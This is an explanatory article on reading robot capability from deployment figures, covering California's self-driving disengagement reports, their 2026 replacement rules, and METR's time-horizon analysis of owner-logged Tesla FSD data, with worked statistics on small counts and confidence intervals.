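# Deployment and commercial figures as measures of robot capability

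## Why robot progress is read from commercial figures

A deployment metric is a figure that comes from operating or selling robots rather than testing them under controlled conditions. Examples include the number of robots that factories install in a year, the number of parcels that a robot arm sorts in an hour, and the distance that a self-driving car covers before a person has to step in. Companies collect these figures to run their businesses, and regulators collect some of them to supervise the companies. Forecasters and investors also use them to judge how quickly robots are becoming more capable, because robotics has few shared tests that measure this directly.

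Robots vary a great deal. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. This definition covers both a welding arm bolted to a factory floor and a driverless taxi.

### What a capability trend needs

A capability trend is a series of measurements, long enough to show a rate of improvement, of how well the best available systems do a task. Building one requires keeping the task and the scoring rule the same from year to year and repeating the measurement as new systems appear. If the task gets easier or the definition of success loosens, scores rise even if the machines haven't improved.

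*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes an example from software. METR tested successive models on a benchmark (a shared test with set tasks and scoring) of software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. It scored each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. Because the tasks and scoring stayed the same, METR could plot the results as a curve, which in 2025 showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR then looked for similar curves in other fields, including mathematics contests, science questions and operating a computer through its screen. Self-driving was the only field in which a machine moves through the physical world, and the only one for which METR used road data instead of a benchmark.

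### Why robotics has few such series

One reason robot test scores are hard to compare is that robots have different bodies. Any language model can take the same written exam, but robots differ in their arms, grippers and cameras, and the same software can do well on one and badly on another. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a simulated test for two-armed robots, ran one set of expert programs on five makes of arm. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, the Franka arm succeeded in 98% of attempts and the Piper arm in 15%. When the task was to hang up a mug, the Franka arm succeeded in only 11%, while the ARX arm, which was slightly worse with the hammer, reached 73%. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of software and body, and a laboratory that buys a new arm can't directly compare its new scores with its old ones.

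Physical trials also take a lot of work, because somebody has to lay out the objects, watch each attempt and put everything back. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that many published results therefore rest on few trials per task. *FailBench* (2026) reports that researchers usually run 20 to 30 trials when they compare policies (the learned programs that turn what a robot senses into movement), and that this is too few to separate the policies with statistical confidence. If a policy succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 43% to 82%, so the policy could be mediocre or good.

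The laboratory itself can also affect results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case from earlier work by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after the room was reorganised, in 0 of 8 from the same starting conditions. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because at a constant success rate of 65%, all eight trials would fail in only about one of every 4,400 sets of eight. Something in the surroundings had probably changed in a way that affected the robot's performance.

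Measured success also depends on who runs the test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of ten robots on which outside teams can test their software over the internet. It reports that measured success had ranged from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. In a comparison of different groups of testers, people who had built the model got better results than others because they learned from each run where to place the objects so that the robot would succeed. To prevent this, testers were shown a reference photograph superimposed on their camera view and moved the objects until the two matched.

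Few laboratories share a test procedure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands with several fingers. Of the papers surveyed, 98 define success, no two in the same way, and only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) adds that reports often omit how many times a person stopped the robot or reset the scene by hand, so similar success rates may involve quite different amounts of human work.

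Researchers have tried to work around these problems for decades. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManipulationNet* that each approach involves a trade-off. Any laboratory can use a standard kit of objects, but nobody checks that the laboratory followed the rules. Competitions provide that check, but teams must travel to one place on one date. Simulation is cheap and open to everyone, but it only approximates the physics of contact.

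High scores on simulated tests can also come from something other than skill. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited five such tests, including LIBERO, on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone. LIBERO requires the robot to follow written instructions, but they built a small model that cannot read, and it came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the test's four parts. They also found that the published scores were enough to prove significance for only 19.8% of claims to a new LIBERO record.

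Humanoid robots have not been rigorously compared with one another for more than a decade. According to *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, by the US standards agency NIST, the last such comparison was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research arm. NIST designed the competition's tests in 2013 and 2014. The agency proposed a successor in April 2026 and is still consulting manufacturers about which tasks to include.

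Some repeated test series are now starting. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities run two policies one after the other on a task the evaluator chose, without knowing which was which, and combined 612 comparisons into a ranking. This avoids the need for identical rooms, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that preferences between pairs do not yield a success rate on a fixed task. A ranking can show that one policy beats another without showing whether either could do a job. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test with ten set tasks for a simulated humanoid, a month after the company's first test with physical arms. Both of the company's tests are at version 0.1 and have no history yet.

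### Five families of substitute figures

Commercial operation produces far more trials than laboratory testing. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that one company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. A sample that large can distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, whereas a perfect score in 20 laboratory trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Commercial work also takes place under real conditions, and companies keep counting year after year, but the task and the scoring rule do not stay fixed.

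The figures that people use in place of benchmarks fall into five families.

| Family | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counts | Robots sold, newly installed or in service | Industrial robots installed in a year |
| Work rates | Throughput, meaning units of work per hour, ideally with the share of errors | Picks per hour in a warehouse |
| Intervention rates | Distance or time between occasions on which a person helps or takes over | Miles per disengagement of a test car |
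| People per robot | Staff needed to support a fleet | Vehicles per remote operator |
| Cost | All costs, human support included, divided by the tasks completed successfully | Cost per delivery |

Some families of figures describe more of a robot's work than others. The International Federation of Robotics, IFR (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, but the count doesn't show what any of them did that year. An intervention rate describes the work more directly, because it measures how often people had to step in while the robots were working.

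### Basic terms

Capability means what a robot can do, at what speed and reliability, on a stated task under stated conditions. Rivière and Denain give a complete example. In a continuous 24-hour run, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. This result applies only to napkins. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

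A robot's operating domain is the set of places and conditions in which it may work, including the kinds of object or traffic it may encounter. The term adapts the car industry's "operational design domain", which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions for which engineers design a driving system. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. For a warehouse arm, the equivalent would be limits on the size, weight and packaging of the items it handles.

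An intervention occurs whenever a person helps, corrects or takes over from a robot while it works. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots work in offices and on campuses, acknowledged that many unusual situations required a person to steer the robot remotely. Each of those episodes is an intervention. A colleague freeing a stuck wheel by hand is also an intervention, but a company that logs only remote control would not record it.

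Fixed automation is machinery that repeats programmed motions in a setting arranged for it, such as an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Adaptive autonomy is the ability to sense and handle objects or situations that nobody programmed in advance. Physical Intelligence's robot showed some of this ability when it folded 50 items it had not encountered before, in a home that was new to it. Both kinds of machine can be fast and reliable, but when a part arrives in the wrong place, fixed automation carries on with the programmed motion or stops.

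### What moves a reported figure

Any of these figures depends on five things. A company that delivers meals with small pavement robots can serve as an invented example.

- Capability. If the robots get better at crossing roads, they need less help and finish more deliveries.
- The difficulty of the work chosen. The company can send its robots down quiet residential streets or through a crowded centre.
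- Economics, which here covers wages, robot prices, the cost of capital and customer demand. When couriers' wages rise, a robot that was too expensive last year may pay for itself, and the company orders more of the same model.
- Rules and permits. A city that lifts its cap on fleet size, or allows a higher speed, raises the unit count or the work rate without any change in the robots.
- What the company counts and discloses. It may or may not log a case in which a remote worker merely confirms that the road is clear, and it may publish only its best district.

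Even figures that sound simple can be hard to compare. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article on China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, reports that companies calculate "items sorted per hour" in different ways, so nobody can compare the results directly. The standards, which apply from 1 April 2027, set common test items, such as a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects.

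The five influences also affect one another. A more capable robot may get a permit for busier streets, where it will need more help, so the intervention rate will show only part of its improvement.

Some arithmetic shows how far a figure and capability can drift apart. Suppose the delivery robots travel 10,000 km a year, and that in the first year they need help once every 100 km on quiet streets and once every 20 km on busy ones. The company publishes a single number, its mean distance between interventions, D. That number follows from

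1/D = q/D_q + b/D_b

where q and b are the shares of the distance on quiet and busy streets, and D_q and D_b are the distances between interventions on each.

| Year | Quiet streets | Busy streets | Distance between interventions, quiet / busy | Interventions | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 km | 7,500 km | 100 km / 20 km | 400 | 25 km |
| 2 | 7,500 km | 2,500 km | 100 km / 20 km | 200 | 50 km |
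| 3 | 2,500 km | 7,500 km | 200 km / 40 km | 200 | 50 km |

In the second year the company moves most of its business to quiet streets, and the published figure doubles even though the robots are no more capable than before. In the third year the robots become twice as reliable on both kinds of street, so the company goes back to the busy centre, and the figure stays the same.

A change in counting could also have produced the second year's result. If the company had stayed on the busy streets but stopped logging half of its 400 interventions, it would have published the same 50 km. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need separate figures for each type of street and a consistent definition of intervention.

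## Miles per disengagement in California's reports

In 2014 California began collecting intervention data on self-driving cars under a single legal definition. Companies that tested these cars on public roads had to report every disengagement to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, and the last published reports cover the year to November 2025.

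### What companies had to report

Under the rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement occurred in a car with a test driver when a fault in the technology was detected and the autonomous mode switched off, or when the driver had to take control immediately for safety. In a car without a driver, a disengagement occurred when someone had to switch the system off for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Braking because the car had failed to detect a cyclist would therefore count as a disengagement, but taking the wheel at the end of a planned test would not.

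Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January, covering 1 December to 30 November. For each disengagement, the report gave who or what initiated it, the type of road, and a plain-language account of the cause. It also listed the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

The regulation did not mention miles per disengagement. Outsiders calculated it as

D = M/N

where M is the autonomous miles and N the number of disengagements. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives enough detail to check one case. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, reported 212 disengagements and 3,669,962 test miles with a safety driver, which yields the published figure of 17,311 miles. Waymo also drove 1,188,928 test miles with nobody at the wheel. Adding those would have raised the figure to about 22,900, so even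 the choice of M matters.

The reports exclude much driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulation, as well as driving by systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions but needs a person ready to take over. Tesla's driver assistance, for which owners keep their own logs, is below Level 3.

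The largest exclusion was driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together reported about 23 million test miles for the three reporting years that span this period, so well over half of Waymo's miles were missing from the disengagement data.

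### The figures from 2015 to 2025

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose quickly at first. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) put the figure at around 5,000 for 2016, four times that for 2015. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) reported a rise from 5,600 to 11,000. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, gives 13,219 for 2019, with Cruise, backed by General Motors, close behind. Crowe (2021) reports in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that both companies then more than doubled their figures in a year.

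Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply in 2021. TechYes reports 292 disengagements that year, up from 21 the year before, at a rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 7,900 miles. Waymo attributed the increase to introducing a new vehicle. Its miles per disengagement have since only partly recovered.

| Selected reporting years | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
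| 2015 | about 1,250 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | about 5,000 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | 160 | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | about 5,200 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | about 1,700 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | – | – |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | no events reported | 177,602 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

From 2015 to 2019, Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled about every 14 months. Extending that trend to 2025 gives around 450,000 miles, more than twenty times what Waymo reported. In 2021 Waymo had not yet begun driverless testing in California, and in September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Miles per disengagement was lower in 2025 than in 2020, so it did not reflect most of that change.

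The state's total test mileage is no better a guide to capability. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records a fall from 9.07 million miles in 2023 to 4.50 million in 2024. The total rose above 9 million again in 2025. Cruise drove 2.65 million of the 2023 miles and lost its driverless permits in October of that year after a serious crash.

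### What a handful of events can show

Zoox, a robotaxi company, had the most miles per disengagement in 2023, but that figure was based on only four disengagements in 710,409 miles. If disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, a count of N typically varies by about √N through chance. That is half of Zoox's count, but only about 8% of Waymo's count of 174 in 2025.

The exact 95% interval for Zoox's 2023 figure runs from about 69,000 to 650,000 miles. In 2025 the company reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, which gives an interval of 39,000 to 99,000. Miles per disengagement fell by two thirds, but the intervals overlap, and the evidence for a real decline is borderline. The true uncertainty is probably larger because disengagements are not independent. A single software fault can cause several before engineers fix it.

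A report of no disengagements also carries information, though less than it may seem. If the true rate is r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

r ≤ 3/n

with 95% confidence. Tesla reported no disengagements in 2019, but its autonomous testing in California that year consisted of one 12-mile trip, according to Claims Journal. The rule therefore shows only that Tesla's rate was probably no worse than one disengagement every 4 miles.

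Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023 over 583,624 miles with safety drivers, which by the 3/n rule would imply a rate no worse than one in about 195,000 miles. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise cars that year blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a collision. Some of this probably happened under the company's deployment permit and so fell outside the report. Cruise may also not have classed some events as disengagements. The 3/n rule accounts for chance in sampling, but it can't correct for events that a company didn't have to report or chose not to count.

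### Nuro's fall in 2025

Chance can't explain the drop in miles per disengagement at Nuro, which is developing robotaxis with Uber. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* reports 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. The 95% intervals for miles per disengagement are far apart, at about 1,700 to 2,500 for 2024 and 570 to 735 for 2025.

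Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that was opposing a ballot measure filed by Uber, presented an average as a limit in its headline. If disengagements happen at random, once every 646 miles on average, about a third of the stretches between them will be longer than 700 miles.

A new vehicle does not explain Nuro's fall, though it was the obvious explanation for Waymo's in 2021. Nuro was fitting its system to the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV, but had not begun testing it autonomously when the reporting year closed. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported on 29 October that people were still driving the Lucids manually, and miles driven that way do not count. Autonomous testing began in December, according to Vimal (2026).

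A letter from Nuro (2026) to the state's utilities regulator lists Toyota Priuses alongside the Lucids, and the Priuses probably drove most of the 2025 miles. Nuro may have tested them on harder streets to prepare for passenger service, tried less mature software on them, or told its safety drivers to step in sooner. The software may also have become less reliable. The published totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

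Nuro's miles per disengagement were no higher in 2024 than in 2019, when The Verge reported 2,022, and they fell by two thirds in 2025. It is hard to believe that the cars' ability followed the same pattern, because the DMV later approved the company's Lucid robotaxis for driverless testing, as Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026) reports. Approval doesn't prove that the cars had improved, but the regulator evidently did not regard the 2025 figure as disqualifying.

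### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

People watched disengagements partly because crashes, which matter more, are too rare for a test fleet to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. In 2013 the US had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths no more often than that, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains this result, which follows from the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

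Injuries are more tractable. The same rule gives about 3.9 million injury-free miles, roughly what Waymo drove with safety drivers in 2023.

Proving that the cars are better than people takes many more miles, because it means telling two similar rates apart. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths at the human rate and about 44 at a rate 20% lower. A count of 44 typically varies by between 6 and 7 through chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test.

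*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind, from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a different method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The normal distribution is a fair approximation at 44 deaths, so the objection matters little there. It doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution.

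Disengagements are frequent enough to count, but using them to judge safety requires knowing how many would have ended in a crash. Robohub describes how Waymo replays each event in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. Some replays show that the driver was just nervous, others that the car would have made a harmless mistake, such as drifting out of an empty lane, and a few that it would have crashed. The total number of disengagements and the average distance between them don't show how common each outcome is, and the proportions can change as drivers, software and routes change.

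### The case against the figure, and for it

Companies criticized the measure for years. After the 2019 results, Waymo said that miles per disengagement gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities, and Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called the idea that disengagements show readiness for commercial service "a myth". A year earlier, Waymo had announced on its blog that its figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement.

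Their best argument was that the figure depends on which roads a company chooses. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs or on freeways, where safety drivers generally need to intervene less often. A developer quoted by The Robot Report said that it drove in difficult conditions because its cars improved faster there. Driving there also worsens the company's figure. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of Aurora, told Claims Journal that a public ranking could also make safety drivers reluctant to switch the system on when traffic looked difficult. Those miles would then count toward neither M nor N.

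Companies also differed in what they counted. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uneasy. According to The Robot Report, if a simulation later showed that the car would have handled the situation, some companies reported the event and others did not. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the regulation covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Two companies with identical cars could have read the rule differently and published very different figures.

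A company's miles per disengagement could also fall because its cars had improved. Once the cars handle one district well, the company has little reason to keep paying safety drivers there. It moves the drivers to new cities, new vehicles or unfinished software, and puts the proven system into commercial service, where California required no disengagement reports. This probably accounts for much of the gap between Waymo's figures after 2020 and the growth of its driverless service, but nobody outside the company can measure the effect because the reports do not separate miles by software version.

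The DMV said repeatedly that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the companies' objections were disingenuous. The regulation already required a description of each disengagement, and he thought companies were not explaining the circumstances adequately. They could have addressed part of their criticism by writing fuller reports.

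The figures were most useful when companies differed enormously. In 2017 Waymo's cars went 5,600 miles between disengagements, Nissan's 208 and Mercedes' about one. Easier streets or lenient counting could hardly explain gaps that wide, and Waymo turned out to be years ahead. In 2025 Zoox's figure was about three times Waymo's. A change of route or a stricter instruction to drivers could easily produce that difference. The gap had been tenfold in 2023, but Zoox's figure that year was based on only four disengagements.

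### What replaced the reports in 2026

Some legislators wanted to extend disengagement reports to commercial services instead of ending them, because the DMV collected no such data once a company moved from testing to deployment. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have required this, but the extension never took effect.

The DMV also considered expanding the reports. The regulatory text published in January (California DMV, 2026) includes an abandoned plan for monthly reports with coordinates, software version and a standard list of causes. Companies would have had to report disengagements regardless of what a later simulation showed, and to count interventions by remote staff in driverless tests. These changes would have addressed several of the old complaints. After industry comments about the burden of reporting routine events, the DMV dropped disengagement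 reporting altogether, saying that disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety.

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies now owe:

| Report | What counts | Who must file |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; Level 3 cars in deployment |
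| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial driverless services |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All tests, but not deployed cars |
| Collisions | Crashes that meet the federal reporting standard | All permit holders |
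| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles on public roads | All permit holders |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports from commercial services were due by 30 September. For the first time, the state collects both the miles of a driverless service and a count of one kind of failure, immobilisation, so analysts can calculate miles per immobilisation for cars that carry paying passengers. This fills the biggest gap in the old data, but the new figures cannot continue the old series because none of the new events corresponds to a disengagement.

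The new categories can also miss failures. If a safety driver takes over because the car has misjudged a gap in traffic while its software and sensors are working normally, a company could argue that no malfunction occurred. A stalled car also does not count as immobilised if it moves off after a remote assistant gives it advice without driving it.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops would probably not count. The 2024 bill instead used a time limit, generally 180 seconds, and would have included the longer stops.

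The new rules also set a minimum amount of testing, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives as 50,000 miles for a light vehicle in each phase, first with a safety driver and then without. By the 3/n rule, a car that completes one phase without a failure has shown a failure rate no higher than about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers are involved in a reported injury about once every 1.3 million miles, so meeting the threshold can't establish that a system is safe, though the threshold can screen out poor ones. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that draws on other evidence.

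Changes in where the cars may drive will affect the new figures as they affected the old ones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in late 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones. If immobilisations are rarer on freeways, as disengagements were, Waymo's miles per immobilisation will fall even if its cars drive as well on city streets as before.

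## Owners' logs of Tesla's driver assistance as a progress curve

California's disengagement reports left out driver-assistance systems, so they don't cover the one Tesla sells. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers take over. The main public record comes from owners who log their own drives, and in July 2025 METR used it to compare progress in driving with progress in software.

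### How owners log their drives

The FSD Community Tracker, a website run by the Tesla owner Elias Martinez, counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct the car. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, for example because the car was about to run a red light, and non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or driving discourteously. A light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement.

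Drivers record problems on the car's touchscreen during the trip, and the tracker's site recognises its top contributors every week (Fortune, July 2025). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has cited the tracker as proof of progress while keeping the company's own data private.

### From miles to a time horizon

For each software version, METR took the mean distance between disengagements, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted them to time, assuming 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. It then multiplied the result by ln 2 (about 0.693). An hour of driving without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task.

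The factor ln 2 converts an average into a 50% point. Suppose a car fails at a constant rate, on average once every k hours. The probability that it drives for t hours without failing is

S(t) = e^(−t/k)

Setting this to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

t = k ln 2

The 50% point is shorter than the average because a few very long stretches without failure pull the average up.

For example, a hypothetical version might go 200 miles between disengagements in the city and 600 on the highway. Over 600 miles of each, it disengages three times in the city and once on the highway. The city miles take 20 hours and the highway miles 10, so the car disengages four times in 30 hours, or once every 7.5 hours. Multiplying by 0.693 gives a time horizon of 5.2 hours.

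Equal weighting matters because the mix of roads changes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles in Tesla's reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. Without equal weighting, that shift alone would lower the invented version's figure from 349 to 326 miles per disengagement.

### Slower than software

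METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's driver assistance had doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. By this measure, driving was improving between a third and a tenth as fast as those fields.

A driving horizon doesn't mean the same thing as a software horizon, however. Long programming tasks are usually harder than short ones, and METR's method for software depends on that relationship. A two-hour drive is mostly more of the same driving, so the driving horizon is just a failure rate expressed in hours. Converting the figures to hours doesn't affect the 20-month doubling time, because METR multiplied every version's figure by the same constants. The doubling time therefore depends entirely on the quality of the owners' logs.

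They also describe only one company's product. METR wrote that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but hadn't published the data needed for the calculation. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. The 20 months therefore probably don't describe the best available system.

### What else could move the curve

Owners choose when to switch FSD on, and METR acknowledged that they may use it only where they know it works. Tesla similarly says in *Article 39*, a submission to support approval in Europe, that traffic, weather and time of day may affect where drivers engage the system, and that its fleet comparisons do not control for these factors.

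Drivers' choices about where to use the software raise the distance between disengagements, but they distort its doubling time only if those choices change. Drivers may learn which junctions cause trouble and handle those themselves, which would make the software appear to improve. They may also come to trust a better version and use it in heavier traffic, which would hide part of the improvement.

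The tracker's overall figure also depends on where the volunteers live. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the underlying data in June 2026 and found 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. At METR's speeds, with equal city and highway miles, the Texas and Oregon figures correspond to time horizons of about 44 hours and 1.4 hours. Some of the gap may be chance, since the data cover only 387 volunteers in all, but a few new contributors in a difficult state could noticeably lower the overall figure.

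Like California's safety drivers, the volunteers differ in how readily they take over, and they also decide for themselves which takeovers were critical. METR describes its input only as the distance between disengagements and does not specify whether non-critical ones count. Including them affects both the level and the trend, because total and critical disengagements have sometimes moved in different directions.

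Published figures from the tracker also disagree. Fortune (2025), citing Martinez, reported in January 2025 that the city figure had risen from 21 to 40 miles per critical intervention. For what appear to be the same two generations of software, Roth gives 129 and 217 miles. Roth's figures are more than five times as high, but the improvement is similar, at 1.7 times compared with 1.9 in Fortune. The tracker may therefore measure change better than it measures absolute reliability.

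### Why 50% success is a low bar

In July 2025 Fortune reported that version 13.2.9, released that May, drove about 340 miles per critical disengagement. Treating those miles as an equal mix of city and highway gives a time horizon of about six hours. That is well above the 50 to 200 minutes METR found for software and reasoning, but the car still needed a driver ready to take over at any moment.

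The reason is that a 50% chance of failure is useful for comparing systems but unacceptable on a road. With a constant failure rate, the longest drive that a car completes with probability p is

t = −k ln p

The hypothetical car with k = 7.5 hours has a 50% horizon of 5.2 hours, but its 99% horizon is 4.5 minutes and its 99.9% horizon is 27 seconds. All three double at the same rate, so choosing 50% doesn't bias the trend, but it does make the car look much closer to driving without supervision than it is.

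How much more reliable the software must become to match the US average depends on how many critical disengagements would have ended in a crash. Tesla puts that average at one major collision per 699,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Version 13.2.9 would have to become about 2,000 times more reliable if every critical disengagement would otherwise have led to a major collision, but only about 20 times if one in a hundred would have.

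Roth calculates that FSD has about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major crash. The ratio is inconclusive because it counts crashes that happened while drivers were supervising the system, and the number of crashes those drivers prevented is unknown.

### The series since METR's study

Version 14 reached customers in October 2025. It was the first significant update in a year, Electrek reported, because Tesla had been concentrating on its robotaxi fleet in Austin. Roth's data show what happened next:

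| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

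The peak at version 14.1 is probably due to a small sample. Only early-access users had that version, whereas Tesla offered 14.2 as a free trial to about 1.5 million cars. Roth reaches the same conclusion, arguing in part that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely moved between the two versions, falling from 99.8% to 98.9%. That argument fails because the share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, which is proportionally as large as the change in miles.

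The failure share for version 14.1 is poorly supported, because a few short records can triple it. The table's percentages exclude volunteers with less than 50 miles of driving. Including them raises the share for 14.1 to 0.6% and leaves the share for 14.2 unchanged.

Roth's code gives version 14.1 a 95% interval of 9,138 to 9,388 miles between disengagements, which can't be right. If disengagements are random, an interval that narrow would require about 21,000 of them over nearly 200 million miles, or half a million miles per volunteer.

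Excluding version 14.1, the distance between critical disengagements roughly quadrupled from version 13.2 to 14.3. However, the share of drives with any disengagement doubled between 14.2 and 14.3. Roth traces this to one release, 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors. An analyst who counted only critical disengagements would miss this sharp decline in performance and see a plateau between those two versions.

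Monthly data show the trend more clearly because they don't depend on dating each version. Averaged over March to May, the share of drives with a critical disengagement was 20.7% in 2022, 6.2% in 2023, 4.9% in 2024, 5.2% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. From 2022 to 2025 the share halved about every 18 months, close to METR's estimate. Over the following year it fell by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 1.5 at METR's rate.

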